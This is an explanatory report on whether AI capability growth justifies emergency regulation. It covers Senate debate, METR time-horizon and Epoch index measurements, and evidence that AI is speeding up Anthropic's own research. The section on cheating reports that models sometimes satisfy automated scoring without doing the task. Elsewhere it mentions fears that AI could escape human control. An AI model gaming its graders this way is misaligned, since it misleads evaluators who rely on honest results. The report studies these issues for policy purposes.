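# Is AI capability growing fast enough to require an emergency regulatory response?

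## The claim and the questions inside it

Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about how urgently the law has to respond to the growing capability of artificial intelligence (AI). Capability means what an AI system can do when somebody tests or uses it. It differs from adoption, since a very capable model can have few users. Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, including those a company has built but not released. Some people want governments to treat the progress of these models as an emergency. Others think that ordinary lawmaking can cope, or that the industry needs little new law.

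### The exchange of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, told the US Senate that AI is a "national emergency" and asked Congress to act at once. He invoked no legal power. Only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act, and no vote followed the speech (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders's bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) had been in a Senate committee since September. He plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

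Sanders based his case partly on speed, describing AI as advancing "at a pace once thought unimaginable". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) also records his warning that systems smarter than people could escape human control. He argued that the health department would shut down a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets companies build and deploy a far more dangerous product without basic safeguards.

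He also pointed to disruptions to air travel, banking and email in the preceding weeks, which he thought could be the start of breakdowns in critical infrastructure. He repeated a statement by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* also lists the experts he relied on, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. According to Sanders, Hinton gives AI a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing human extinction within a few decades. Sanders granted that the fears might prove misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry".

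Some of these reasons are more relevant to urgency than others. An outage supports his case only if AI caused it. The poll he cited, in which 81% of Americans thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI, is evidence of public demand for a law but not of how fast capabilities are growing.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, replied that the emergency label was wrong and could itself do harm. It noted that fears of thinking machines go back at least to the 1950s and resurfaced in 2019 over public access to GPT-2, a language model that now looks basic. It argued that making companies seek government approval would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst, and that the lost benefits would be hard to count. AI already helps people respond to natural disasters, spot hazards at worksites and find cooling towers that may harbour Legionnaires' disease. Cato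 also worried that if officials declare an emergency now, the public may not listen when a real one comes, such as a widespread cyberattack.

The two sides disagree less about the speed of AI progress than their language suggests. Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* described 2026 as a year of rapid expansion in capabilities, with the first models able to conduct advanced cyberattacks. Cato also accepts that a true AI emergency could happen, but it disputes that the present situation is one, and it worries more than Sanders does about the harm a false alarm would do. Its account of past false alarms shows that experts can be wrong, but it is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-2 could not attack a computer network and some 2026 models can. Neither side bases its argument on a measurement of how fast capabilities are growing.

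### The claim and its four questions

Between Sanders and Cato lies a claim that people in AI policy make often: **AI capabilities are growing quickly, but not so quickly that governments must use emergency measures instead of ordinary law.**

Ordinary statutes and rules go through debate, consultation and phased entry into force. An emergency regulatory response is binding government action that skips or shortens those stages because the people taking it judge waiting too dangerous. A senator's speech or a company's voluntary promise does not qualify because neither is binding government action.

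The border between the two is blurry. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay by writers who expect AI to change the labour market slowly, treats "extraordinary" intervention as a matter of degree. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts activity because of harms that people anticipate but have not yet seen, burdens parties who would not themselves do the harm, or relies on unilateral authority such as an executive order. A pause on AI development that Congress debated and passed normally would rank high on precaution and burden but low on unilateral authority. Sanders's bill is therefore a drastic measure taking an ordinary legislative route. If emergency responses are defined by procedure, the bill becomes one only if Congress cuts the usual stages short to pass it.

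The claim bundles together four questions that have separate answers and need separate evidence:

1. How fast are AI capabilities growing?
2. Is the growth accelerating?
3. How near are present systems to causing serious harm?
4. Would ordinary law arrive in time?

**Rate.** Researchers usually measure growth in AI capability with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare many models. When a measure grows exponentially, its doubling time gives the rate in a single number.

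**Acceleration** means that the growth rate itself rises, so the doubling time shrinks. It is easily confused with exponential growth, in which a score that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 at equal intervals gains more points each time but keeps the same doubling time. The mechanism that worries people most is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which then speed it up further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. He sees models before the public does, which gives his statement some weight, but he also has a large commercial stake in how governments respond.

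**Nearness to harm.** A high score on a test of general ability does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. The risk of misuse depends largely on whether a given capability helps attackers more than defenders. AI as Normal Technology argues that businesses adopt new tools slowly, but concedes that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits. Slow economic effects are therefore weak evidence that the risk of misuse is low.

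The pace of AI growth should be compared with the response lag, which is the time from recognising a problem to having a binding measure in force. Dangerous capabilities arrive before ordinary regulation can take effect in the rapid case, and after it in the slow case. The claim is that growth is fast but the slow case is more likely.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows why a growth rate cannot settle the matter alone. Suppose a test gives every model a score, and models become seriously dangerous at a score of 1,024. (The numbers are invented, and no real test has so clean a danger line.) With a constant doubling time,

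months left = doubling time × log₂(danger score ÷ present score)

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to go.

| Case | Score today | Doubling time | Months until 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and far away | 1 | 4 months, constant | 40 |
| Fast, far away and accelerating | 1 | 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | about 26 |
| Slow and close | 800 | 24 months, constant | about 8.5 |

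If ordinary law takes 30 months, it arrives ten months early when growth is fast and constant from a low start, and about four months late when the same growth accelerates. In the slow case it arrives more than 21 months late, even though the score takes six times as long to double. Ranking the dangers by doubling time alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

Acceleration is hard to see early. In the accelerating case, the first doubling takes 4 months and the second takes 3.6, a difference of about twelve days that ordinary noise in test results could easily hide. By the tenth doubling the interval is under seven weeks, but by then the score has reached the danger line.

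The growth rate also determines how much extra time a legislature has if the danger line is higher than people feared. If the line were four times higher, at 4,096, the slow measure would take four more years to reach it. The fast one, at a constant doubling time of four months, would take only eight more months, which is little time for a legislature.

### Who holds which position

Cato sees no emergency and wants light rules, as does Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours markets. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warned that a regulatory standard can become a false baseline of safety, with companies doing only enough to meet it when they might otherwise have competed to be safer. President Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and in September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the largest AI companies.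 His approach differs from Cato's, which combines restraint toward the companies with firmer limits on the government. Cato objects that the executive branch can already impose heavy sanctions on an AI company without a specific statute or predetermined rules to bind the government.

AI as Normal Technology also opposes extraordinary measures, though it calls for much more government action. Its essay argues that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months, so restricting access gives only a short delay, which governments should use to make society more resilient to attack. This is work for normal policymaking, but the essay warns that if policymakers neglect it, they may later have to take extraordinary actions that are more onerous and less effective.

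Another group, which includes Amodei, thinks that growth is fast enough to need legislation soon and wants it to come through the ordinary process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines a federal law with five elements, including outside testing and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller internal research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

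Curi (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* that Sanders's prepared remarks cited Amodei among the industry figures who warn about losing control of AI. But Amodei rejects the pause Sanders wants, calling it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A person can share Sanders's alarm about the pace of AI progress and still disagree with him about what to do.

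The position of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is harder to classify. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and would let developers pass each capability threshold only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. It calls for shared standards among developers but doesn't name a body to enforce them.

Outside the companies, the lawyers Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, want Congress, rather than the states, to act decisively now. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, would require independent reviewers inside AI companies right away and give a commission six months to produce a first report, so that a new Congress could legislate from the spring. She also wants the commission to say what emergency action the government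 could take in the meantime, which suggests that even supporters of ordinary legislation worry about the gap before a law takes effect. Many Democrats in Congress, and some Republicans, favour federal safety standards or mandatory incident reports, but they have yet to agree on a bill (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026).

Sanders is now the best-known advocate of drastic measures, and the senator-elect from Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals. In the same week as the speech, a campaign group called Irreplaceable began pressing for a halt to all frontier AI development, on the model of the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress enough time to write good law. His argument depends heavily on how long ordinary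 regulation would otherwise take.

Others would prepare emergency powers now and use them only if stated conditions arise. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced such a bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or disable a model. An April op-ed in The Progressive, *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), had already asked for such authority, arguing that California makes companies report AI catastrophes but no public body has the power to respond. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Frazier (2026) is concerned with civil liberties and wants these powers limited before anyone invokes them. Frazier writes for Cato, whose reply to Sanders endorses discussing such powers, so a preference for light rules today is compatible with planning for an emergency.

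Thierer doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. This objection is serious when an attack unfolds in hours, but it is weaker when testers find a dangerous capability before a company releases the model, because officials would then have some time to decide.

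## Measuring how fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of the rate of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon answer almost everything on a given test correctly. Researchers then write a harder test, but they can't plot its scores on the same trend line as the old ones unless both tests share a unit, such as human working time.

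### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation has five steps.

1. METR assembles tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. The original collection combined three sets. One held 66 single-step jobs that take a developer between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, held problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.
2. Skilled people attempt the tasks while METR times them. According to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, METR paid them extra for speed or success. They failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, so one very slow tester has little effect.
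3. The model attempts the same tasks, with no time limit and a generous allowance of text. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.
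5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

where t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon and k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% gives an 80% horizon of H ÷ 4^(1/k), which is always shorter than H.

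The gap between the two horizons can be very large. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a horizon of 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%. Those two points imply a k of about 0.53. On that curve, the model fails about a quarter of the tasks that take a person two hours, yet completes about a third of those that take 56 hours. A 14-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person 14 hours, so a user cannot count on getting such a task back finished. The hours measure the person's time, not the model's running time.

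### The series from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for the main models up to February 2026. The table below includes these and adds estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copies METR's data file, and Claude Mythos Preview, from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The last row comes from press reports of METR's newest update. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

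| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

METR published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. The exponential trend continues on tasks that a program can check, though models still do worse than people on work that needs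 judgement. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest 50% horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. The new results, at about a working week (40 hours), are at the top of her January range but well below her revised guess. The new suite contains different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it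 suggests that she revised her forecast too far in response to one striking result.

### How the starting date changes the rate

Anyone who fits a line through these points has to decide where to begin. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update to the method, gave three doubling times for three starting dates:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
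| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the power of 365 divided by the doubling time in days. If the doubling time falls by a little over half, the yearly factor rises almost fivefold, so two people can honestly describe very different rates of growth from the same chart.

This also explains why some press coverage misreports METR's original paper, which gave a doubling time of about seven months, using models from 2019 on. Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is closer to the pace of the more recent models. The November figure of 3.6 months looks like a dramatic speed-up from seven months, but almost no change from four.

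The November figure is also about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in METR's January table. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks and corrected its analysis between the two estimates.

Both the long window and the short one can mislead. A trend line that starts in 2019 assumes a constant growth rate from GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon, to systems that write whole programs. If the rate changed along the way, the line averages the old and new rates and matches neither. A line that starts in 2024 uses fewer models, so one unusual release can change its slope. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, METR's original paper already mentioned a possible doubling time of three to five months from 2024, but only six data points supported it.

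The same post argues that the faster pace will probably not last. It links the pace to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Companies could expand this training quickly while it took up a small share of their computing budgets. Once the share is large, they can expand it only as fast as the whole budget grows. The post predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027.

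The 2026 figures allow a rough test of the three growth rates in METR's table. GPT-6 Astra came about 210 days after Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of 12 hours. From that starting point, the three rates predict horizons of about 25, 36 and 62 hours for Astra, and the reported value is about 40. The rate since 2023, a doubling time of a little over four months, comes closest. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too uncertain to rule out the other two rates, but the comparison does not suggest that growth has slowed back to the old seven-month doubling time.

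### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines benchmarks into a single score for each model. Todd says it uses 37 benchmarks, covering subjects well beyond software.

A plain average would not work, since a score of 80% on an easy test means less than 30% on a hard one, and few models have taken every test. Epoch instead fits a statistical model from educational testing, item response theory, in which each AI model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D:

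predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Suppose several models score around 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one. Epoch can use their results to estimate how much harder the new test is, and then place a later model on the same scale even if it was tested only on the new one. This lets Epoch extend the index after individual benchmarks saturate.

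The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and Epoch fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scores 125.8, o1 142.3 and GPT-6 Astra 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about eight points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and from GPT-5 to Astra the score rose about 16 points a year. By all three measures, the score has risen steadily since 2024 at nearly twice the earlier speed.

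One measure climbs steadily while the other doubles every few months because they use different units. In Epoch's formula, a gain of a fixed number of points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. The index therefore works like a logarithm, as the decibel scale does. Every ten-decibel increase means ten times the power, so a sound whose power grows exponentially rises in a straight line when measured in decibels.

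As a rule of thumb, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The paper's main complaint, however, is that neither scale reflects real research work. Using this conversion, 15 points a year is three doublings, or one every four months. The doubling time is 4.3 months at 14 points a year and 3.75 months at 16. These values are close to those that METR's data give directly.

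A comparison over two equal periods of 21 months shows the same agreement, and also shows that both measures sped up:

| | GPT-4 to o1 (March 2023 to December 2024) | o1 to GPT-6 Astra (December 2024 to September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 4 to 40 minutes | 40 minutes to about 40 hours |
| Months per doubling | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| ECI | 125.8 to 142.3 | 142.3 to 167 |
| ECI points per year | 9.4 | 14.1 |

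The calculation uses only the models at either end of each period, and METR measured Astra on a newer set of tasks, so the decimals are unreliable. But Epoch's index also began rising faster, and errors in METR's data on human working times cannot explain that, because the index covers many subjects and does not use those times.

The rule of thumb is less reliable for a single model. Todd used a related conversion, from Anthropic's internal version of the index, to predict that Claude Mythos Preview would have an 80% horizon of about six hours. Naam puts the measured value at four hours. Anthropic's version uses different benchmarks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines that version separately, concerns progress inside one company. Todd suspects that mathematics drives the upper end of the public index more than coding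 does. If so, a company that concentrated on mathematics could raise its score without becoming much better at other work.

### Growth on cyberattack tasks

Neither measure isolates the skills that make a model dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cyberattack tasks that models can complete on their own. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it found that the newest models exceeded the earlier trend on these tasks. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, or about sevenfold growth a year.

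The cyber result is more relevant to an emergency than the general ones because attackers can use cyber skills directly. It gives no support to the hope that dangerous skills lag behind general ability. It is less useful as an independent check on METR because, in both cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, a program can check whether the attempt succeeded. If companies find it easier to train models on such tasks, both measures will grow faster than capability as a whole.

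### How these measures can mislead

The January version of METR's suite had 228 tasks, up from 170, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. The longest took 30 hours, according to Todd. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of those at least some of the time. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. When a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends heavily on its few failures, so a lucky run on two or three tasks can move it by many hours.

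This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The noise also affects any growth rate calculated from the newest model. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the central estimate implies a doubling every 3.4 months, while the low end of the interval implies 4.7 months and the high end 2.1 months. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real.

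METR's tracker describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks METR had in May, so Mythos Preview has only a lower bound. Measurement was therefore weakest in the months when models were gaining the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed much longer ones. The November update adds these, but longer tasks make the next weakness worse.

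#### The human times

Paying several experts to spend a week each on a test problem is expensive, so for many of the longest tasks METR estimates how long a person would take instead of measuring it. The measurements it does have may come from only a few people. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the sample of testers extremely small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers or become dangerous.

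*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent re-analysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less certain. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting the attempts at which people failed, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

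Because the chart's scale is logarithmic, if METR overstates every human time by the same factor, all the points move up together and the slope stays the same. Witkin's objection is therefore strong against a claim such as "this model can do a week of work" but much weaker against a claim about the growth rate. Even the larger error, a factor of 2.3, is only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the reported rate.

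Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler points out that the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which METR's public data cannot rule out. If so, they would have finished sooner than a typical tester, so long tasks would look shorter than they should, and true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. METR's estimates for tasks that nobody has completed could make the slope too steep or too shallow.

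Growth in time horizons is also hard to interpret because a task's difficulty for AI systems does not rise evenly with the time it takes a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. It found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Above and below that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. A model whose time horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

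Most of the growth between GPT-4 and o1, from four minutes to 40, fell within this easy stretch, so part of the apparent progress of 2023 and 2024 was an effect of the scale. A trend line that begins in 2024 is partly inflated for the same reason. But the period from o1 to Astra begins above the easy stretch and still gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. If anything, Fithian's result makes the contrast between the two periods in the table above larger, because the slower growth was mostly within the easy stretch.

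#### Cheating and corrections

Automatic scoring lets METR run thousands of attempts cheaply, but a model may satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. METR then has to choose whether to count the attempt as a success, count it as a failure or leave it out, and each choice produces a different horizon. In June 2026 it published three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and said the figures were not robust. For a model that cheats often, the reported horizon depends on METR's rule about cheating as well as on the model's skill.

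METR also corrected its own analysis in March 2026, lowering the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and discussed the change in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Todd's figure of 14 hours for Opus 4.6 predates the correction, and the corrected value is 12 hours. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five weeks of progress. Because the correction lowered the horizons of recent models, it also lengthens the doubling times in the January table, but only by a few percent. This accounts for a small part of the difference between January's 89 days and November's 110.

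#### What a long horizon means

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most work, and Witkin lists several of the differences that METR has described. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgements of value. No task involves other independent agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. These features could raise the horizons of all models without affecting the trend, or they could raise them more each year as companies train on tasks that a program can check.

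Cotra raises a different problem, which affects only very long tasks. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A project that would take one person a month is much easier to divide, and a project of several years nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably finish 80-hour pieces and organise the pieces themselves, they might make progress on projects of any size. Time horizons longer than a few weeks would then be uninformative, because a model that could do a month of work would differ little from one that could do a year of work.

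Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. She mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A task that a hundred people could finish in three days would count as three days long, however many hours they worked in total.

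## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

The time horizon and Epoch's index have both risen quickly but fairly steadily since 2024. A legislature can plan for steady growth, even when it is steep, by estimating when a dangerous capability will arrive and working back from that date. But if AI systems shorten the doubling time by helping to build their successors, that date will move closer while the legislature is still working on a bill. Much of the case for emergency action therefore depends on whether AI is speeding up its own development, and by how much.

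### The feedback loop

The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that sufficiently capable machines could help design more capable successors. In this feedback loop, a better model raises the output of the researchers who use it, and more research output leads to a better model.

Economists measure the strength of each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Let a be the elasticity of research output with respect to model capability, and b the elasticity of capability with respect to research output. A 1% gain in capability raises research output by a%, which then raises capability by another ab%. If ab is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the gains fade. If ab is above 1, each round adds more, and growth sustains itself.

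*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models several such loops running at once and shows that the net acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. Its back-of-the-envelope calculation suggests that the loops are currently too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

A loop that fades still speeds up progress. Suppose that outside inputs, such as computing power and staff, keep growing at a steady rate. In this simple version, the loop multiplies the growth they cause by 1 ÷ (1 − ab):

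| Product of the elasticities (ab) | Growth rate compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0 | the same |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | no steady rate; growth keeps accelerating |

A company could therefore move twice as fast because of AI and still be well short of a self-sustaining loop. The growth rate doubles as the product rises from 0 to 0.5, then reaches ten times its original level at 0.9. If the product rose steadily, progress would look only moderately faster for a long time and then speed up sharply. The table leaves out delays, which matter because training a model takes months.

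The product could also stop rising. Discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones, which lowers b. In a July report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, writes that some research steps also have to wait for earlier ones, which could delay a runaway even after AI has automated research. On the other side, Todd describes a financial loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power.

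Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might get better at the benchmarks that AI researchers optimise for without getting better at other valuable work. Test scores would then rise faster while the models' usefulness, and perhaps their danger, grew at the old rate.

Many people use "recursive self-improvement" in a stricter sense than the feedback loop described here. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully on its own, and says that AI has not reached that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns that AI assistance with research does not prove that self-improvement is sustained, since each cycle's gains must add to the capacity for the next. So a company can truthfully deny that recursive self-improvement has arrived even when AI is already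 making its research much faster.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training compute (the computing power used to build a model), headcount, the efficiency of algorithms and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

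*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

METR published its assessment on 5 November. Its main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the assessment at length and reports METR's interpretation that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress, at the historical rate, in the last year. The other published estimates vary widely.

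| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

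The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects statistical uncertainty under one method of analysis. Changing the method gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two readings of the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how fast it was improving, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison with them misleading and 1.4 too low. The difference matters for policy. If Anthropic was slow before October 2025, part of its acceleration is catching up, and the industry as a whole may have sped up much less.

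The public version of Epoch's index supports some caution, because its best score has risen at a nearly constant 14 to 16 points a year since 2024. But that index covers released models, and METR also had data on unreleased ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs ended between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the Haiku card's estimate was lower than METR's because it lacked the newest of these data. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in the rate, but he thinks the internal models rule out that interpretation. If he is right, public trackers will detect an acceleration months after the companies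 do.

METR's staff had not expected this result. METR explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute, so other inputs would probably have to grow remarkably fast to produce a marked acceleration. The project team still disagrees internally, but most members now accept a figure of about two. Their earlier doubts make the finding more credible, since they had little reason to look for it.

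The estimate compares only two periods, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's pace rose once and then held steady or is still rising. Lawmakers could adjust to a single jump by shortening their schedule. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which would suggest that the pace is still rising.

### Why Anthropic sped up

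METR says it is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration, although Anthropic's compute may have grown quickly throughout. Faster compute growth would be the obvious explanation, because companies have long improved their models by training them with more compute.

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace about 1.8 times. In the simple model above, that corresponds to a product of about 0.45, assuming the feedback was negligible before. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loops cannot yet sustain themselves.

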